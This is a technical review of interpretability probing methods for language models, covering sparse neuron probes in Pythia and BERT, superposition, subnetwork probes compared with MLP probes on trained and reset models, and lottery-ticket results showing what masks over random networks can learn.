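Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested grammatical properties such as tense, number and case in 36 languages. They compared the last layer of multilingual BERT with fastText, an older set of word vectors in which a word has the same vector in every sentence. On average, about 35 of BERT's 768 dimensions were enough to capture most of what the probe could find, compared with about 10 for fastText. With two dimensions, the probe removed 31% of the uncertainty about a property in fastText, around twice as much as in BERT. With 50 dimensions, the gap shrank to five percentage points. So BERT spreads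 the information over more dimensions, though two of them could largely separate past from present tense in English.

This probe is nonlinear because each value has its own covariance matrix, so the boundary between two values can be curved. It also assumes that the vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, which they often don't. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that the estimated information eventually fell as they added dimensions, which true mutual information can't do. They therefore reported the highest estimate reached so far as a lower bound. The 35 dimensions are those this probe could use, and a probe that fits the vectors better might need fewer.

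### Exact search

Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017), in *Sparse Classification*, solve the k-sparse problem exactly, with a small squared penalty added. Their cutting-plane method can rule out most subsets without fitting a classifier to them. Let s be a list of switches, one per neuron, and let c(s) be the lowest cost a classifier can reach with the neurons that are on. If the switches may take values between 0 and 1, c is convex (bowl-shaped), so it never falls below any of its tangents:

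c(s′) ≥ c(s) + ∇c(s) · (s′ − s)

Fitting one subset therefore gives a lower bound on the loss of every other subset. After each fit, the method uses all the bounds so far to find the subset whose loss could be lowest, and fits that one next. It repeats this until no remaining subset could beat the lowest loss found.

Suppose there are four neurons, A to D, and k is 1. Fitting A gives a loss of 10 and slopes of −2, −1, −3 and −6 for A to D. Replacing A with B removes A's slope and adds B's, so B's loss must be at least 10 + 2 − 1 = 11. C's must be at least 9 and D's at least 6. The method tries D next and finds a loss of 8. D is the best neuron because 8 is below the lower bounds for B and C, so the method doesn't need to fit either of them.

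In simulated data where 30 of 1,000 features mattered, the exact method selected close to the right 30 once it had enough examples, whereas L1 kept adding irrelevant ones. The exact method took seconds to minutes, with a three-minute limit, while L1 took less than a second.

Gurnee and colleagues used exact search on language models, but only among the 50 neurons with the largest difference of means, and with a limit of one minute, which it often reached at larger k. Any guarantee of optimality covers only those 50 neurons and the error on the training data. They compared the methods by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true positives it finds):

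F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The scores below are on new data, averaged over models and features, using the best layer in each case.

| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
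| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The difference of means works as well as any other method at k = 1 and only slightly worse at k = 8, and it takes much less time. Eight random neurons reach 0.755, so a moderately good score from several neurons is weak evidence that those neurons are special.

### Refitting after selection

Selection by class means or mutual information provides no weights, so the researcher has to fit a classifier to the chosen neurons. Selection by weight provides weights, but they were fitted to the full set of neurons and may not work for a subset. Suppose two neurons are copies of each other, each with a weight of 0.5, and the classifier labels a word a verb when the weighted sum exceeds 0.6. A verb that activates both neurons at 1 gets a sum of 1. If selection drops one copy, the sum falls to 0.5 and the classifier misses the verb. Refitting can raise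 the remaining weight to 1, which brings the sum back to 1.

Refitting the classifier on the selected neurons can raise accuracy a lot. On English part-of-speech tagging with a translation model, Dalvi and colleagues got 93.5% accuracy from all the neurons. With only the top 10%, accuracy was 69.8% with the old weights and 89.1% after refitting. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) reports 90.2% for BERT with the top 20% of neurons and the old weights, but 95.9% with only the top 4% after refitting.

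Refitting the classifier also helps when the neurons are badly chosen. In Dalvi and colleagues' experiment, it raised the accuracy of the bottom 10% of neurons from 15.8% to 80.6%. A high score after refitting can therefore come from a good classifier on mediocre neurons, so the ranking has to be tested separately. Even the 89.1% from the top neurons is below the 91.6% that Dalvi and colleagues got by giving each word its most common tag.

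### The cost of naming the neurons

To describe a sparse probe, one has to say which neurons it reads and with what weights. There are C(3072, 5) ways to choose five neurons out of 3,072, so naming them takes

log₂ C(3072, 5) ≈ 51 bits

Five weights and a constant, at 32 bits each, add 192 bits, for a total of 243. A dense linear probe for the same yes/no question has 3,073 parameters and takes about 98,000 bits. The 243 bits include the whole classifier, unlike Cao and colleagues' figures for subnetwork probes. Seventeen such probes, one for each universal part-of-speech tag, take about 4,100 bits in total. Each probe could store arbitrary yes/no answers for at most 243 words.

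The search, however, covers all 3,072 neurons, and the description length of the final probe doesn't reflect how many candidates the search rejected. If every neuron were just a coin toss on each of 20 examples, the best of the 3,072 would still match about 18 of the 20 labels, assuming the probe can also reverse a neuron's sign. With 6,000 examples, the best would match only about 52% of the labels, so large datasets mostly remove this problem, and testing on new examples exposes what is left. New examples don't help when the dataset contains a misleading pattern, because a wide search is also likely to find a neuron that follows the pattern.

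### Why the choice of basis matters

How many neurons a probe needs depends on the basis, the coordinates used to write the activations. A function that sets negative numbers to zero turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, to (1.41, 0), the function changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Because the results differ, replacing the neurons after a non-linear function with rotated mixtures of them changes the model.

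Leaving aside the normalisation steps, one can rotate everything the layers write to the residual stream, and reverse the rotation wherever a layer reads from it, without changing the model's output. But a property that used to lie on a single coordinate may then be spread over hundreds, and a 1-sparse probe would no longer find it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a basis privileged when the architecture encourages features to align with its coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues therefore reserve the word "neuron" for activations just after the non-linear function in the MLP. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' 35 "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's final output, where the architecture does not encourage this alignment.

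In practice, the residual stream's coordinates are somewhat special (it has a "privileged basis"). Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute this to the Adam optimiser, which rescales each parameter's updates separately. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this with a 12-million-parameter model that had no privileged basis in its residual stream when trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam. A sparse result in the residual stream may therefore be partly due to the optimiser.

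Even in a privileged basis, superposition can prevent features from having neurons of their own. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains that a model can give its features perpendicular directions only if it has at least as many dimensions as features. With more features than dimensions, directions must overlap. Gurnee and colleagues show how a model can still tell the features apart. Their construction places five features at equal angles around a circle of radius 1.203, so two numbers represent all five. Each feature is read by taking the dot product with its direction, subtracting 0.447 and setting negative results to zero. When one feature is present, its own dot product is 1.447, its two neighbours' are 0.447 and the other two are negative. The readings are therefore exactly 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for the rest.

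This works when only one feature occurs at a time. If two features that aren't neighbours occur together, both of their readings are 0, and the feature between them reads 0.447 although it is absent. Superposition therefore causes the least error for features that never occur together. The circle illustrates how a model can store features in the residual stream. Researchers understand less well how neurons compute with features in superposition.

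### Two-word phrases in seven Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues looked for both shared and dedicated neurons in seven models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons to 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons. They probed every layer for more than 100 features in ten categories, including parts of speech, programming languages, and facts about people, such as occupation.

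Two-word phrases such as "social security" are good candidates for superposition because there are far more of them than neurons, and only one can end at any given token. For each of 21 phrases, Gurnee and colleagues compared 2,000 passages ending in the phrase with 8,000 ending in one of its words paired with a different word. Many individual neurons separated the two sets almost perfectly.

On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model was active for both "prime factors" and "International Coven". But summing the activations of three such neurons from the same layer of the 1-billion-parameter model separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination observed. All three neurons responded to "social security", but each also responded to a different set of unrelated phrases.

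Neurons with several meanings don't prove superposition by themselves, since a model with enough dimensions could also mix its features across neurons. Gurnee and colleagues argue further that the models respond correctly to more names and phrases than they have neurons, which is plausible, but they didn't count them. In early layers, single neurons detected the phrases better than random mixtures of neurons did, which suggests that the features line up with individual neurons to some extent. These layers also have unusually large input weights and negative constants, as the circle construction would predict, although something else could have produced them.

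### Neurons for French and for Go

The results were different for features that describe a whole passage, such as its language. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activations over a passage and found single neurons that were active almost only in one context. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model responds to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages.

Gurnee and colleagues then set context neurons to zero throughout the text and measured the model's loss (its error in predicting the next token). In the 70-million-parameter model, removing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and barely affected other languages. This is evidence that the model uses the neuron. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one context neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Gurnee and colleagues do not say that this was also a French neuron,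 and their examples from that model include one for US patent documents. Single neurons therefore seem to matter less in larger models, but the two figures don't measure how much less for French.

Removing single neurons had less effect on facts about people. The model could answer questions about a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive, almost as well after a neuron that detected that fact was removed. The model may have computed the fact in an earlier layer, or other neurons may hold the same information.

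It is also hard to show that a neuron has only one meaning. The French neuron responds to French names in English text, and many of the code neurons don't activate on comments. Researchers could easily miss a rare second meaning among billions of tokens.

### The effect of scale

To see how sparsity changes with model size, Gurnee and colleagues used adaptive thresholding to reduce k, the number of neurons in the probe, from 256 to 1. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons for the same performance. Programming languages and facts about people followed this trend, but the number of neurons needed for parts of speech and two-word phrases hardly changed with model size. For some of the simplest features of the text, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons.

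Gurnee and colleagues suggest that increasing a model's size has two opposing effects on how many neurons a probe needs. A larger model has room for rarer features, so a fact that no single neuron tracks in a small model may get its own neuron in a large one. But a large model can also split a broad feature. A small model may have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting online, so a probe for capitals needs more neurons in the large model.

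### Composition, negative examples and rare features

Because of splitting, a low score at k = 1 with a high score at k = 3 is ambiguous. It may indicate superposition, or the property may be composed of simpler ones. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for a person's gender and for whether they are alive. A probe for living female footballers could combine those with a neuron for football and do well with three neurons, without superposition. If the property is a union, such as "athlete" covering several sports, one can check whether only one of the neurons is active for each person. This check doesn't work for living female footballers, because all three neurons should be active together.

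Gurnee and colleagues needed many neurons to probe for whether a factual statement was false. Performance kept improving up to about k = 1,024, where accuracy reached 90%. They suspect the probe learned to recognise signs of an unexpected ending rather than falsehood.

The choice of negative examples also determines what the probe finds. If a dataset for "politician" contains only names of politicians and other people, a neuron for politics in general will do well, while a neuron for people will do well if the negatives are random words. Some neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found by probing for types of athlete responded to anything about the sport, and the ice hockey neuron seemed to be a neuron for Canada.

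A high F1 score on a balanced test set can overstate how specific a neuron is to a rare feature, even when the negatives are a fair sample. Suppose a neuron is active on 95% of the words in paper titles and 1% of all other words. On a test set with 1,000 of each, its F1 score is 0.97. But if only one word in a thousand in ordinary text belongs to a title, over 90% of the neuron's activations there are on other words. Gurnee and colleagues found a milder case in a neuron with an F1 score above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers. Titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were on section headings.

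## Subnetwork probes on trained and untrained models

Cao and colleagues tested their subnetwork probe on trained and random versions of BERT-base, with an MLP probe for comparison. A good probe should score high on the trained model and low on the random ones. According to their abstract, the subnetwork probe does better than the MLP probe on both measures. Their results fully support this for the trained model but only partly for the random ones.

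### The comparison with an MLP probe

The three tasks are part-of-speech tagging, dependency parsing and named entity recognition. In parsing, a word counts as correct only if the probe identifies both the word it depends on and the type of link, such as "subject". Named entity recognition is scored by F1 because most words aren't part of a name, so a probe that found no names would still have high accuracy.

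The subnetwork probe uses its default mask, which has one switch per column. The MLP probe, MLP-1, has a full-rank hidden layer. Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT as a reference. All three methods use the same head for a given task.

One of the two reset models, the reset encoder, keeps BERT's trained word vectors but has random weights in the twelve layers above them. The other, the fully reset model, has random word vectors as well.

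| Task | Model | Subnetwork | MLP-1 | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Trained | 93.39 | 90.25 | 95.69 |
| | Reset encoder | 87.53 | 86.53 | 86.47 |
| | Fully reset | 71.53 | 69.16 | 84.42 |
| Parsing | Trained | 86.86 | 76.65 | 89.93 |
| | Reset encoder | 54.31 | 54.09 | 79.10 |
| | Fully reset | 39.84 | 42.81 | 74.48 |
| Names | Trained | 87.94 | 84.80 | 93.68 |
| | Reset encoder | 68.09 | 69.35 | 81.80 |
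| | Fully reset | 30.83 | 53.25 | 70.08 |

On the trained model, the subnetwork probe scores higher than MLP-1 on all three tasks, by about 3 points on tagging and named-entity recognition and 10 on parsing. Its parsing score is 77% of the way from MLP-1's score to that of fine-tuning.

On the reset models, the subnetwork probe scores higher than MLP-1 in three of the six comparisons, including both for tagging, and lower in the other three. The only large difference is for names in the fully reset model, where the subnetwork probe scores 30.83 and MLP-1 scores 53.25. Cao and colleagues write that the subnetwork probe is much less accurate on random models for parsing as well as names. But its parsing score is 3 points lower than MLP-1's on the fully reset model and 0.2 points higher on the reset encoder.

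Even the 3-point difference may be due to chance, since the paper reports one score per case and no repeated runs. When Cao and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty on open switches, the subnetwork probe's parsing score on the fully reset model varied between 39.84 and 43.36 with no clear trend. MLP-1's score of 42.81 is within that range.

The 22-point difference for names may exaggerate how much less the probe can learn. A probe that labels no names gets an F1 score of zero, even though it is right about most words. A very low F1 can therefore mean that the probe labels few words as names when the model provides little useful information.

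### The gap between trained and reset models

The difference between a probe's scores on the trained and reset models is a fairer test of the probe than its score on random models alone. By this measure the subnetwork probe does better in every case:

| Task | Reset model | Subnetwork gap | MLP-1 gap | Fine-tuning gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Encoder | 5.86 | 3.72 | 9.22 |
| | Full | 21.86 | 21.09 | 11.27 |
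| Parsing | Encoder | 32.55 | 22.56 | 10.83 |
| | Full | 47.02 | 33.84 | 15.45 |
| Names | Encoder | 19.85 | 15.45 | 11.88 |
| | Full | 57.11 | 31.55 | 23.60 |

Parsing provides the best evidence for the subnetwork probe. The probe beats MLP-1 by 10 points on the trained model but by almost nothing on the reset encoder, so its advantage depends on the trained weights. Fine-tuning, by contrast, reaches 79% even on the reset encoder, because it can learn to parse starting from random weights.

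Tagging is a weak test because the word vectors alone are enough for most words. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) found that a probe on BERT's word vectors, before any layer had added context, got 89% of tags right. The reset encoder keeps those vectors, so every method scores about 87% on it. On the fully reset model, the subnetwork probe's gap for tagging is less than a point larger than MLP-1's.

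### Stronger penalties

The scores above come from the weakest of four penalties on open switches. A stronger penalty removes more of the model, and the scores on the trained model fall:

| Penalty λ | Tagging: trained / reset encoder | Parsing: trained / reset encoder | Names: trained / reset encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.39 / 87.53 | 86.86 / 54.31 | 87.94 / 68.09 |
| 5 | 92.41 / 87.20 | 85.99 / 54.93 | 84.48 / 65.18 |
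| 25 | 90.66 / 86.23 | 83.12 / 54.41 | 72.26 / 57.82 |
| 125 | 84.86 / 86.10 | 74.49 / 53.70 | 50.67 / 57.56 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that their probe is consistently more selective than MLP-1 except at the strongest penalty. This is nearly right, but for names at λ = 25, the gap between their probe's scores on the trained model and the reset encoder is 14.44 points, slightly smaller than MLP-1's 15.45. At this setting, their probe also scores over 12 points lower than MLP-1 on the trained model.

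At λ = 125, the heavily pruned trained model scores lower than the reset encoder on both tagging and names, even though the full model clearly encodes both. Cao and colleagues say only that this penalty seems to force too much sparsity. The switches cover the weight matrices but not the constants that each layer adds, which may explain the result. In a newly initialised BERT those constants are normally zero, so once most of the weights are gone, the trained word vectors can reach the head almost unchanged. The trained model keeps its constants, which were learned to work with weights that the mask has removed.

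### The 72-bit result

Cao and colleagues also plotted accuracy against complexity in bits, varying the coarseness of the subnetwork probe's mask and the rank of the MLP-1 probe. The subnetwork probe was more accurate at every level of complexity, even when they counted each MLP parameter as one bit. With only one mask bit per matrix, or 72 bits, it still did well at tagging and parsing, while MLP-1's accuracy dropped steeply at about 20,000 bits.

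However, the two probes differ in more than their number of bits. Even at 72 bits, the subnetwork probe's head takes all 768 numbers in BERT's output as input. The search can also leave every switch on, which makes the probe just the head applied to the unpruned model. For part-of-speech tagging and named entity recognition, this is a dense linear probe.

MLP-1 has no such fallback, because its hidden layer replaces BERT's output. At rank 1, the matrices U and V shrink to single columns u and v, and the layer computes

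UVᵀx = u(v · x)

The probe's only information about a word is the number v · x. The next step in Cao and colleagues' formula, LayerNorm, keeps only the sign of that number, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They don't discuss this. LayerNorm subtracts the mean and divides by the spread. If u is (1, 2, 3), a word with v · x = 2 gives (2, 4, 6) and a word with v · x = 10 gives (10, 20, 30). LayerNorm turns both into (−1.22, 0, 1.22). A word with v · x = −2 becomes (1.22, 0, −1.22). The head therefore receives one of two vectors and can predict at most two of the 17 tags.

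The left-hand end of the plot therefore compares a head that receives 768 numbers with one that receives little more than a yes or no. MLP-1 was bound to fail there, however few bits tagging takes. Its drop at 20,000 bits fits this explanation, since 20,000 bits at one bit per parameter corresponds to a rank between 10 and 25. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe could compress ELMo's vectors to ten numbers with hardly any loss in tagging accuracy, so a bottleneck should start to reduce accuracy at around that size or below.

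A fairer baseline would add the hidden layer's output to BERT's vector, as BERT's own layers do. A rank-1 MLP would then make a small change to the head's input, much as a 72-bit mask can.

### The missing linear probe

Cao and colleagues report no results for a dense linear probe, which they consider too weak to find non-linear patterns. Without those results, nobody can tell how much the mask adds to the head. On tagging, the mask would add little more than a point if the head alone reached 92%, but about 13 points if the head reached 80%. The MLP-1 results can't replace the missing ones, because MLP-1 also trains a new layer and may do better or worse than the head alone.

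Other studies suggest that a linear probe could compete strongly on tagging. Durrani and colleagues reached 95.9% with a linear classifier on 4% of BERT's neurons. They used different data and tags, so their result doesn't show that a linear probe would beat 93.39% here, but it does cast doubt on whether reading tags from BERT requires pruning.

A second useful baseline would let the MLP probe draw on earlier layers, as a mask can. Tenney and colleagues give their probe a weighted sum of all layers, with one trained weight per layer and one overall scale. This adds 14 parameters for BERT-base. Access to earlier layers might explain some of the 10-point advantage in parsing.

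### The missing control task

The paper also has no control task. Training the probe on randomly assigned tags would show how well a mask and its head can memorise words on a trained model. The reset models don't show this, because the probe relies on the model's own layers and may fail on a random model because those layers contain nothing useful.

A related kind of probe provides an example. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, put a series of trained vectors in front of the sentence and have the frozen model answer by predicting a symbol for the right tag. There is no trained classification head. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with 117 million parameters, alongside an MLP probe and a linear probe:

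| Probe | Tags, trained model | Tags, random model | Control task, trained model | Control task, random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.28 | 13.14 | 74.48 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 47.89 | 69.58 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 38.84 | 48.75 | 35.76 |

Always guessing the most common tag would give 12.58% accuracy on the real tags. The prompt is by far the best probe when judged by the random model, because it learns almost nothing there, but the worst when judged by the control task, with a selectivity of 19.80 against 40.81 for the linear probe.

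Li and colleagues attribute the conflict to a flaw in control tasks. A control task is supposed to measure the probe alone, but all three probes memorise more random tags on the trained model than on the random one, so the score also depends on the model. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to tests on random models. The prompt's 13% on the random model doesn't show that it can't memorise, since it learned 74% of the random tags on the trained model.

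A mask also changes what the model's layers compute. In principle, the default mask has enough switches to store tags for thousands of words, and training a mask can sometimes produce an accurate subnetwork even from random weights. Low scores on the reset models therefore don't show how much of the subnetwork probe's accuracy on trained BERT comes from learning the task rather than finding what BERT already encodes.

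### Where the subnetworks are in the model

The mask also shows which parts of the model survive pruning. Cao and colleagues counted the attention weights that remained in each layer. In trained BERT, the subnetwork for tagging lay lowest, followed by those for parsing and names. In the reset encoder, the remaining weights were spread evenly over the layers for every task. This control makes it unlikely that the search favours certain layers for a given task regardless of what the model has learned.

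To prune as much as possible, Cao and colleagues chose the strongest penalty that kept accuracy within 10% of fine-tuning. By their published scores, this is λ = 25 for tagging and parsing but λ = 5 for names, because λ = 25 lowers the score for names to 72.26. The stronger penalty might therefore have removed some of the higher-layer weights that remain in the subnetwork for names. On the reset encoder, no penalty brings parsing or names within 10% of the fine-tuned reset encoder, and they don't explain which penalty they used there. Their count also leaves out the weights in BERT's MLP steps, which make up two thirds of the weights in its layers.

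They present the order as a reproduction of the one that Tenney and colleagues found with ordinary probes, mainly on the 24-layer BERT-large but also on BERT-base. Tenney and colleagues located each property in two ways. One is the average layer in the probe's weighted sum,

Σ ℓ · sₗ

where sₗ is the weight on layer ℓ and all the weights add up to 1. The other uses a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If Δₗ is the improvement from adding layer ℓ, the expected layer is

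Σ ℓ · Δₗ / Σ Δₗ

The expected layer and the probe's layer weights can disagree. In an invented example, a probe scores 70 from the word vectors alone, 88 when layer 1 is added, and 90 only when layer 12 is added. The expected layer is (1 · 18 + 12 · 2) / 20 = 2.1, although the probe may put most of its weight on layer 12.

Tenney and colleagues place names after parsing in their abstract but leave them out of the ordering in their results section. Many names are easy to classify from layer 1 onwards, which gives a low expected layer, while harder distinctions, such as between an organisation and a country, keep improving in the higher layers. The two studies therefore agree that tagging comes before parsing, but whether they agree on names depends on the measure.

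The order also holds only on average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", Tenney and colleagues' probes first classified "toronto" as a place. They reclassified it as an organisation, the sports team, only after the layers at which they identified it as the one being "smoked".

### Later models

No study seems to have directly replicated Cao and colleagues' comparison on a later model using masks, MLP probes and reset models together. Later studies mostly use masks to answer other questions. For example, in *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained image models and a small BERT on rules with two conditions, such as one shape being both inside another and touching it. They searched for a separate subnetwork for each condition and often found one.

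Conmy and colleagues repeated the test on random models with their version of the method, which has no trained head. They shuffled the weights within the attention matrices and the constants in the MLP steps instead of drawing new ones, which disrupts what the model does but keeps the typical size of its activations. On these shuffled models, the score hardly changed with the size of the subnetwork. This is some evidence that the search doesn't readily create an ability the model lacks. However, the trained model already performed their tasks in its own output, so the result doesn't carry over directly to tagging with a trained head.

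Li and colleagues also came closest to replicating the layer analysis. They switched off whole attention heads in GPT-2 small (the parallel units that make up an attention step, unrelated to the classification head), always keeping 96 of 144. With a linear probe on the last layer, names came out higher in the model than tags, as in BERT. But phrases, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference came out lower than tags, although they are usually considered harder. With prompts instead of the linear probe, the order from lowest to highest was semantic roles, coreference, phrases, names and tags. With an MLP probe on a weighted sum of layers and no pruning, it was tags, phrases, semantic roles, names and coreference.

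Each subnetwork keeps two thirds of the attention heads, so its position, the average layer of those heads, must lie between 4.5 and 8.5, and an even spread gives 6.5. Small differences can therefore change the order, though Li and colleagues averaged over five runs. The three methods give three different orders for the same model, so a subnetwork's position depends on the probe as well as on where the model processes the property.

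## What a mask can learn by itself

A subnetwork probe only keeps weights or sets them to zero, but training its mask is still a form of learning, because it uses labelled examples to choose among an enormous number of networks. Setting a weight of 0.5 to zero changes it by 0.5, which may be more than fine-tuning would have changed it. If the search can build a part-of-speech tagger from weights that had nothing to do with parts of speech, the tagger's accuracy isn't evidence that the model could already identify them. Random networks contain no learned abilities, so training masks on them shows how well the search can do by itself.

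### Masks over random image classifiers

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) froze all the weights of small image classifiers, including those in the output layer, at their random starting values and trained only a mask. Each weight had an adjustable number m and was on with probability σ(m) at each step, much like the random switches of a subnetwork probe. The networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST) or small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Both tasks have ten classes, so guessing gives 10% accuracy.

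| Network | Task | Mask over random weights (%) | The same with rescaling (%) | Trained weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Digits | 95.3 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| 2 convolutional layers | Photographs | 64.4 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| 4 convolutional layers | Photographs | 65.4 | 71.7 | 75.4 |
| 6 convolutional layers | Photographs | 65.3 | 76.3 | 78.3 |

Rescaling enlarges the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones, so if a layer loses half its weights, the other half are doubled. The scores are slightly inflated because each comes from the best pruning level. The masks for the two larger networks also overfitted, doing better on the training images than on new ones, so Zhou and colleagues had to stop training early.

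Their explanation is that masking is a kind of training. In an earlier experiment, they trained a digit classifier in the ordinary way. They then reset the weights to their random starting values and set the ones that had ended up small to zero. This alone raised accuracy from 10% to nearly 40%. Keeping only the weights that had ended up large without changing sign raised it to about 80%. Many of the weights that the mask sets to zero were moving towards zero during training, so the mask does part of what training would have done.

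A network can also learn just by choosing between fixed random values for each weight, without setting any to zero. In *Slot Machines* (2021), a similar digit classifier with two values per connection reaches 97.0% accuracy this way. The choice takes one bit per weight, the same as a mask.

In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) did the same for ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. They gave every weight a score, kept the top 30% in each layer, and updated the scores with the same approximation that Mallya's group used. A subnetwork of 20.6 million random weights, taken from a network of 69 million, classified 73.3% of images correctly. A smaller network with 21.8 million trained weights scored the same, though training all 69 million gives 78.1%.

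### Why a random network contains good subnetworks

Ramanujan and colleagues argue informally that a wide enough random network very likely contains a subnetwork close to a good network. Let q be the small probability that a given subnetwork is close enough. If there are S subnetworks, the probability that none is close enough is roughly (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as the network gets wider and S grows rapidly. This calculation treats the subnetworks as independent, although they share weights.

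*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) proves that a wide enough random network with 2l layers will, with high probability, contain a subnetwork that approximates any given target network with l layers and bounded weights. The subnetwork's output is within a chosen error ε of the target's for every input in a bounded region, and no weights need to be trained.

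The idea is easiest to see for a target with one weight, f(x) = wx. Let the random network send x through n units with random weights a₁ to aₙ between −1 and 1, and add up the results. If the mask keeps a set S of these units, the network computes

(sum of aᵢ for i in S) · x

so the mask has to find weights that add up to roughly w. Suppose w is 0.43 and the pool contains 0.83, −0.41, 0.27, −0.66 and 0.58. The closest single weight is 0.58, which is off by 0.15. But 0.83 − 0.41 is 0.42, which is off by only 0.01.

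Malach and colleagues approximated each target weight with a single weight from the pool, which requires about 1/ε random weights for an error of ε, or about 100 for an error of 0.01. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) uses sums of weights instead. Each additional weight doubles the number of possible sums, so the pool only has to grow with log(1/ε). Ten weights have 1,024 subsets, and by a rough calculation about six of them will sum to within 0.01 of the target.

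Real networks have non-linear functions between layers. A unit that sets negative results to zero responds only to positive inputs when its incoming weight is positive, and only to negative inputs when that weight is negative. The mask can therefore choose one subset of units for positive x and another for negative x. Repeating this construction for every weight in the target gives the full theorem, and the construction explains why the random network needs two layers for each layer of the target. For a target of width d, Pensia and colleagues need a random network of width about d · log(dl/ε), whereas the first proof needed about d⁵l²/ε². They also show that the width can't be made much smaller for two-layer networks.

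Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) extended the theorem to attention in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*. An attention step multiplies two words' vectors by two weight matrices in a row to compute how much one word should attend to the other, so random attention already has the two layers that the proof requires. In a small test with two-dimensional inputs, the error halved for about every 12 dimensions they added to the random network. They also trained masks over random versions of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and with suitably scaled weights the loss came close to that of trained models.

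These theorems don't apply directly to BERT. The proof for transformers leaves out the normalisation layers, and the random network has to be larger than its target, so a random BERT might contain a small tagger but not another BERT of the same size. The theorems also prove only that a good mask exists. Malach and colleagues point out that no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find the best one, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard. We need experiments to find out how much a search actually builds.

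### Masking instead of fine-tuning

Masks over trained language models learn new tasks about as well as fine-tuning does. *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two on eleven tasks with three models. For BERT, the mask had one switch per weight in the upper ten of the model's twelve layers, about 71 million in total. The classification layer's weights were random and also masked, so training did not change the value of any weight.

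| Task | BERT, fine-tuned | BERT, masked | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags | 97.7 | 97.7 | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Names | 94.6 | 94.5 | 94.9 | 93.9 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.3 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 94.5 |
| Paraphrases | 86.1 | 86.8 | 89.8 | 88.5 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 69.2 | 69.5 | 78.2 | 69.2 |

The only large gap is for RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) on the last task, which has the smallest dataset, with 2,500 training examples.

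The result for tags could mean that BERT had already sorted the words. The sentiment result is more worrying. Zhao and colleagues plotted BERT's vectors for whole reviews in two dimensions. Positive and negative reviews were mixed together in the original model but almost completely separate after masking, as they were after fine-tuning. So masking had rearranged the vectors to suit the classifier. However, a two-dimensional plot of 768-dimensional vectors can fail to show a direction that separates the two groups, so a linear probe on the unmasked model would have been a better test.

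They also blended the weights of a masked model and a fine-tuned one in varying proportions, and accuracy stayed nearly constant across the full range. This suggests that the two methods arrive at similar solutions. If so, a high score from a mask with one switch per weight supports the same conclusion as a high score from fine-tuning, that the model is a good starting point for learning the task.

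### Counting what a mask can memorise

The masks in these experiments have hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of switches, far more than the 72 in the smallest subnetwork probe of Cao and colleagues. To see how much this matters, suppose first that the classification head is fixed, so that n switches can produce at most 2ⁿ different labellings of a dataset. Now let a coin toss give each of the dataset's N words a yes/no label. Even the best of the 2ⁿ labellings will almost certainly have an accuracy of no more than about

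½ + √(n · ln 2 / 2N)

The 12,541 training sentences in the tagging experiment contain about 200,000 words if they average 16 words each. This gives the following limits:

| One switch per | Switches | Highest accuracy on coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix | 72 | 51% |
| Column | 55,296 | 81% |
| Weight | 42,467,328 | 100% |

With 72 switches and a fixed head, a mask can memorise practically nothing, because it can only select from at most 2⁷² labellings, which the model's weights and the head determine before the search uses any labels. If one of these labellings tagged 93% of words correctly, that would be strong evidence that the trained weights contain something closely related to parts of speech. With one switch per weight, there are so many possible masks that counting them can't rule out memorisation, although a search may not find a mask that memorises every label.

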